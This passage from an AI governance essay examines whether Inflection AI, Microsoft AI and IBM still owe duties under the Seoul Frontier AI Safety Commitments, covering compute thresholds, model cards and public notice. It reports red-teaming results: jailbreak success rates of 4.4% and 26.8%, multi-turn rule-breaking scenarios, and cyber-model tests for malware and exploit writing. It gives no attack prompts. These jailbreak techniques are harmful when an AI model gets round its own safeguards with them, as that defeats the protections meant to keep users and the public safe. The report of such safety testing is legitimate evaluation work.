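That is about 70% of the EU's threshold and 7% of California's. The figure excludes reinforcement learning, which would have taken the model over the EU threshold if it used more than about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 43% of the earlier total. So the framework may well not have applied to MAI-Thinking-1, which would explain why the report puts structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". Microsoft AI also states that the model does not lead the field, so it probably wasn't a frontier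 model under the Seoul definition either.

Microsoft AI did a lot of other safety work. Its testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios of five to ten turns each to try to draw the model into breaking its rules. The company also tried about 9,500 prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. Simple techniques succeeded 4.4% of the time and adaptive ones 26.8%, roughly in line with rival models. It also tested how well the model refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But, like IBM's AttaQ score, these tests don't measure how much a harmful answer would help someone.

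The model cards, the short documents that Microsoft publishes with each release, add little on this point:

| Model | Testing most relevant to severe risks | Framework named on the card | Risk rating on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | None on the card, which refers to the technical report | No | None |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash (June 2026) | Benchmarks for cybersecurity and secure coding | No | None |
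| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash (July 2026) | Malware, attacks on infrastructure, complete exploits | No | None |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash (August 2026) | Benchmarks for cybersecurity and secure coding | No | None |

Microsoft examined the cyber model for severe risks more closely than the others, although it has only 5 billion active parameters and is unlikely to be near any legal threshold. *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes tests of whether the model could write malware, find flaws in critical infrastructure and develop a working attack from start to finish. The model solved none of the tasks on ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, and an unnamed independent assessor reported no critical-severity findings. Microsoft also restricts the model to approved customers of its security-scanning system. The company did not include a rating under the framework, which should have been easy with this much evidence.

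Microsoft may have followed its framework even though the ratings are missing. The company rates only models that the first round of benchmarks flags, and it promises to publish those ratings. A model gets no rating if it is outside the framework's scope or isn't flagged. But the public can't tell which of these happened, or whether Microsoft checked at all. Microsoft could clear this up with one line on each model's card.

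This will matter more for newer models. In October 2026, Suleyman told staff that a new base model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider. MAI-Base-2 has 80 billion active parameters, so it would have passed the EU line after about 21 trillion tokens. If Microsoft trained it on as many tokens as MAI-Thinking-1, training took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the framework should apply.

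A month later, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced MAI Code 2, which the company says reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. This puts Microsoft AI at or close to the frontier, at least in coding. Former Inflection staff may therefore be working on frontier models again, at a signatory that has a framework. Inflection itself has neither frontier models nor a framework.

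### Three cases for a company that has left

If the commitment lapsed or moved to Microsoft, Inflection would owe nothing in any of the following cases. I think that counts against both answers, because at least two of the cases involve real risks that only Inflection can manage.

Inflection AI still serves its old model. When its founders left, the company promised in *The new Inflection* to make "no immediate changes" to Pi. A year later, Pi still had millions of users. *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* (Mittal, 2025) describes how the company removed Pi from WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal to save money, but many loyal users moved to its own apps and began talking to Pi aloud, which kept costs high.

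If the commitment became dormant once better models had overtaken the one behind Pi, Inflection's duties towards that model would end even though people were still using it every day. This makes sense for the duties about training, which is over, but less sense for those about deployment. A carmaker that closes its factory is still expected to warn drivers if the brakes turn out to be faulty. Similarly, a company that serves a former frontier model should keep watching for severe misuse and be ready to withdraw the model, because no one else can do either. The overdue framework would have been the natural place to say so.

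If the old model came to add little danger, the company could reduce its monitoring, but it should base that judgement on evidence about the model, not on the date of a competitor's release.

**It fine-tunes another company's frontier model.** The Seoul definition of a frontier model depends on what the model can do, not on who first trained it or how much compute the last stage took. If Inflection adapted a model that matched the world's best, and the result still did, Inflection would have a frontier model again and its dormant commitment would apply again. Inflection could argue that the adapted model belongs to someone else, since the commitments refer to signatories' own models ("their frontier AI models"). That argument is fair when a company rents a model through the developer's service and the developer keeps its own filters in place. It is much weaker when the company has its own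 copy of the weights.

Microsoft's one-third rule is more lenient. When Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into another company's model, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, so only fine-tuning above about 3.3 × 10²⁴ brings the model into scope. A company could teach a model to answer detailed questions about viruses with 10²² operations, only 0.3% of that threshold. The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to its effect. Microsoft seems to recognise this, since MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a fine-tuned version of a coding model and received the closest examination.

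Under a sensible rule, the fine-tuner would rely on the original developer's tests for whatever it left alone and would test what it changed. A firm that taught a model to sound warmer could check that the model still refused dangerous requests and kept its other safeguards. A firm that trained a model on laboratory protocols would need to measure how much more the model could now help a novice. IBM could face the same question of what to test if it customised other developers' models for its clients.

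**The signatory resumes large training runs.** Inflection has already gone part of the way. Mittal, its chief technology officer, wrote in March 2025 that the company had "resumed training pipelines", which suggests that they had stopped. The new models were smaller ones for businesses, some small enough to run on a handheld device. Nothing in his account suggests a return to the frontier, so the new training would not have revived the company's dormant duties under the commitments.

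Suppose an investor offers Inflection enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times what it used for Inflection-2. On the lapsed view, it can train and release the model without a framework. On the dormant view, its duties return at some point between the decision to train and the final test, but nobody has agreed when. If Inflection had published a framework in February 2025, the answer would already be in writing. It is also easier for a company to promise to stop before it has an expensive model to give up. The framework would have been of little use that year but quite valuable this year, which is the best argument for requiring one from companies below the frontier.

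### Whether a signatory owes public notice

Under the Seoul text, signatories whose approaches to meeting the commitments change will explain the change and their reasons for it "through public updates". It is unclear whether leaving the frontier counts as such a change.

The clause allowing signatories to change their approach arguably doesn't cover leaving the frontier. It opens by referring to "the evolving state of the science", so the signatories were probably thinking of better tests and thresholds. A change of approach also implies that a company is still trying to meet the commitment, and on this reading a company that leaves the frontier has stopped trying.

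I think Inflection's departure from the frontier counts as a change that requires notice. The clause covers companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs, and a company that stops building frontier models has changed its approach to all of them. The clause is also meant to help outsiders tell a considered change from neglect, which they need most when a company goes quiet. If only small changes required notice, a company would have to explain revising a threshold but not abandoning the whole effort.

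The clause fits IBM less well because IBM's approach didn't evolve. Paragraph VII, on transparency, is a better basis for a notice from IBM. IBM could answer, "We have no frontier model, so the earlier paragraphs do not yet apply to us."

Both the philosophy of promising and international law support giving notice. Scanlon argues that someone who has led others to expect an action, but won't carry it out, must take reasonable steps to prevent them from suffering significant losses, and that a timely warning is often enough. It's debatable whether anyone has suffered a significant loss by relying on Inflection's signature, but a warning would take very little effort. International law is stricter about procedure. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, even a country with a good claim that circumstances have changed must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why.

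White told Tech Brew that because Inflection is a public benefit corporation, people are entitled to ask how they know the company won't "just make some decision and abandon us". He was talking about customers and users, but the governments at Seoul could ask the same question.

A notice that Inflection had left the frontier would have revealed little, because White had already told journalists. A company that hadn't disclosed its departure might worry that announcing it would scare off investors and customers. The embarrassment would be real, but it hardly outweighs a promise to be transparent.

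A more serious worry is that a developer could use a notice to declare itself below the frontier, drop its framework and continue building powerful models. To prevent this, the notice should include evidence that outsiders can check, such as benchmark scores, and the developer should state what would bring the commitments back into force. Outsiders could then expose a false notice more easily than they can challenge a developer that says nothing.

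Companies that stay at the frontier have also retreated from their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Stelling and colleagues likewise found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without a clear justification. These retreats are more dangerous than Inflection's because these companies have the strongest models. But critics could compare the old text of their commitments with the new, while Inflection has left nothing to compare.

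Microsoft has a useful format for such updates. It promises to publish material revisions of its framework within 30 days of adopting them, and keeps a dated log of what changed. A departing signatory could do the same in a few lines. Inflection's notice might read:

> Inflection AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 but did not publish the safety framework due in February 2025. We now build smaller models for businesses, and the attached test scores show how far they are from the most advanced models. We will continue to monitor every model we serve for severe misuse. Before starting any training run above 10²⁵ operations, or releasing any model that comes close to the most advanced, we will publish a framework with thresholds and conditions for stopping.

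IBM could use most of the same wording. It would replace the sentence about a change of business with one stating that no Granite model has matched the most advanced models, and attach the scores. The British government could then link to each notice from its list of signatories, which so far records only companies joining.
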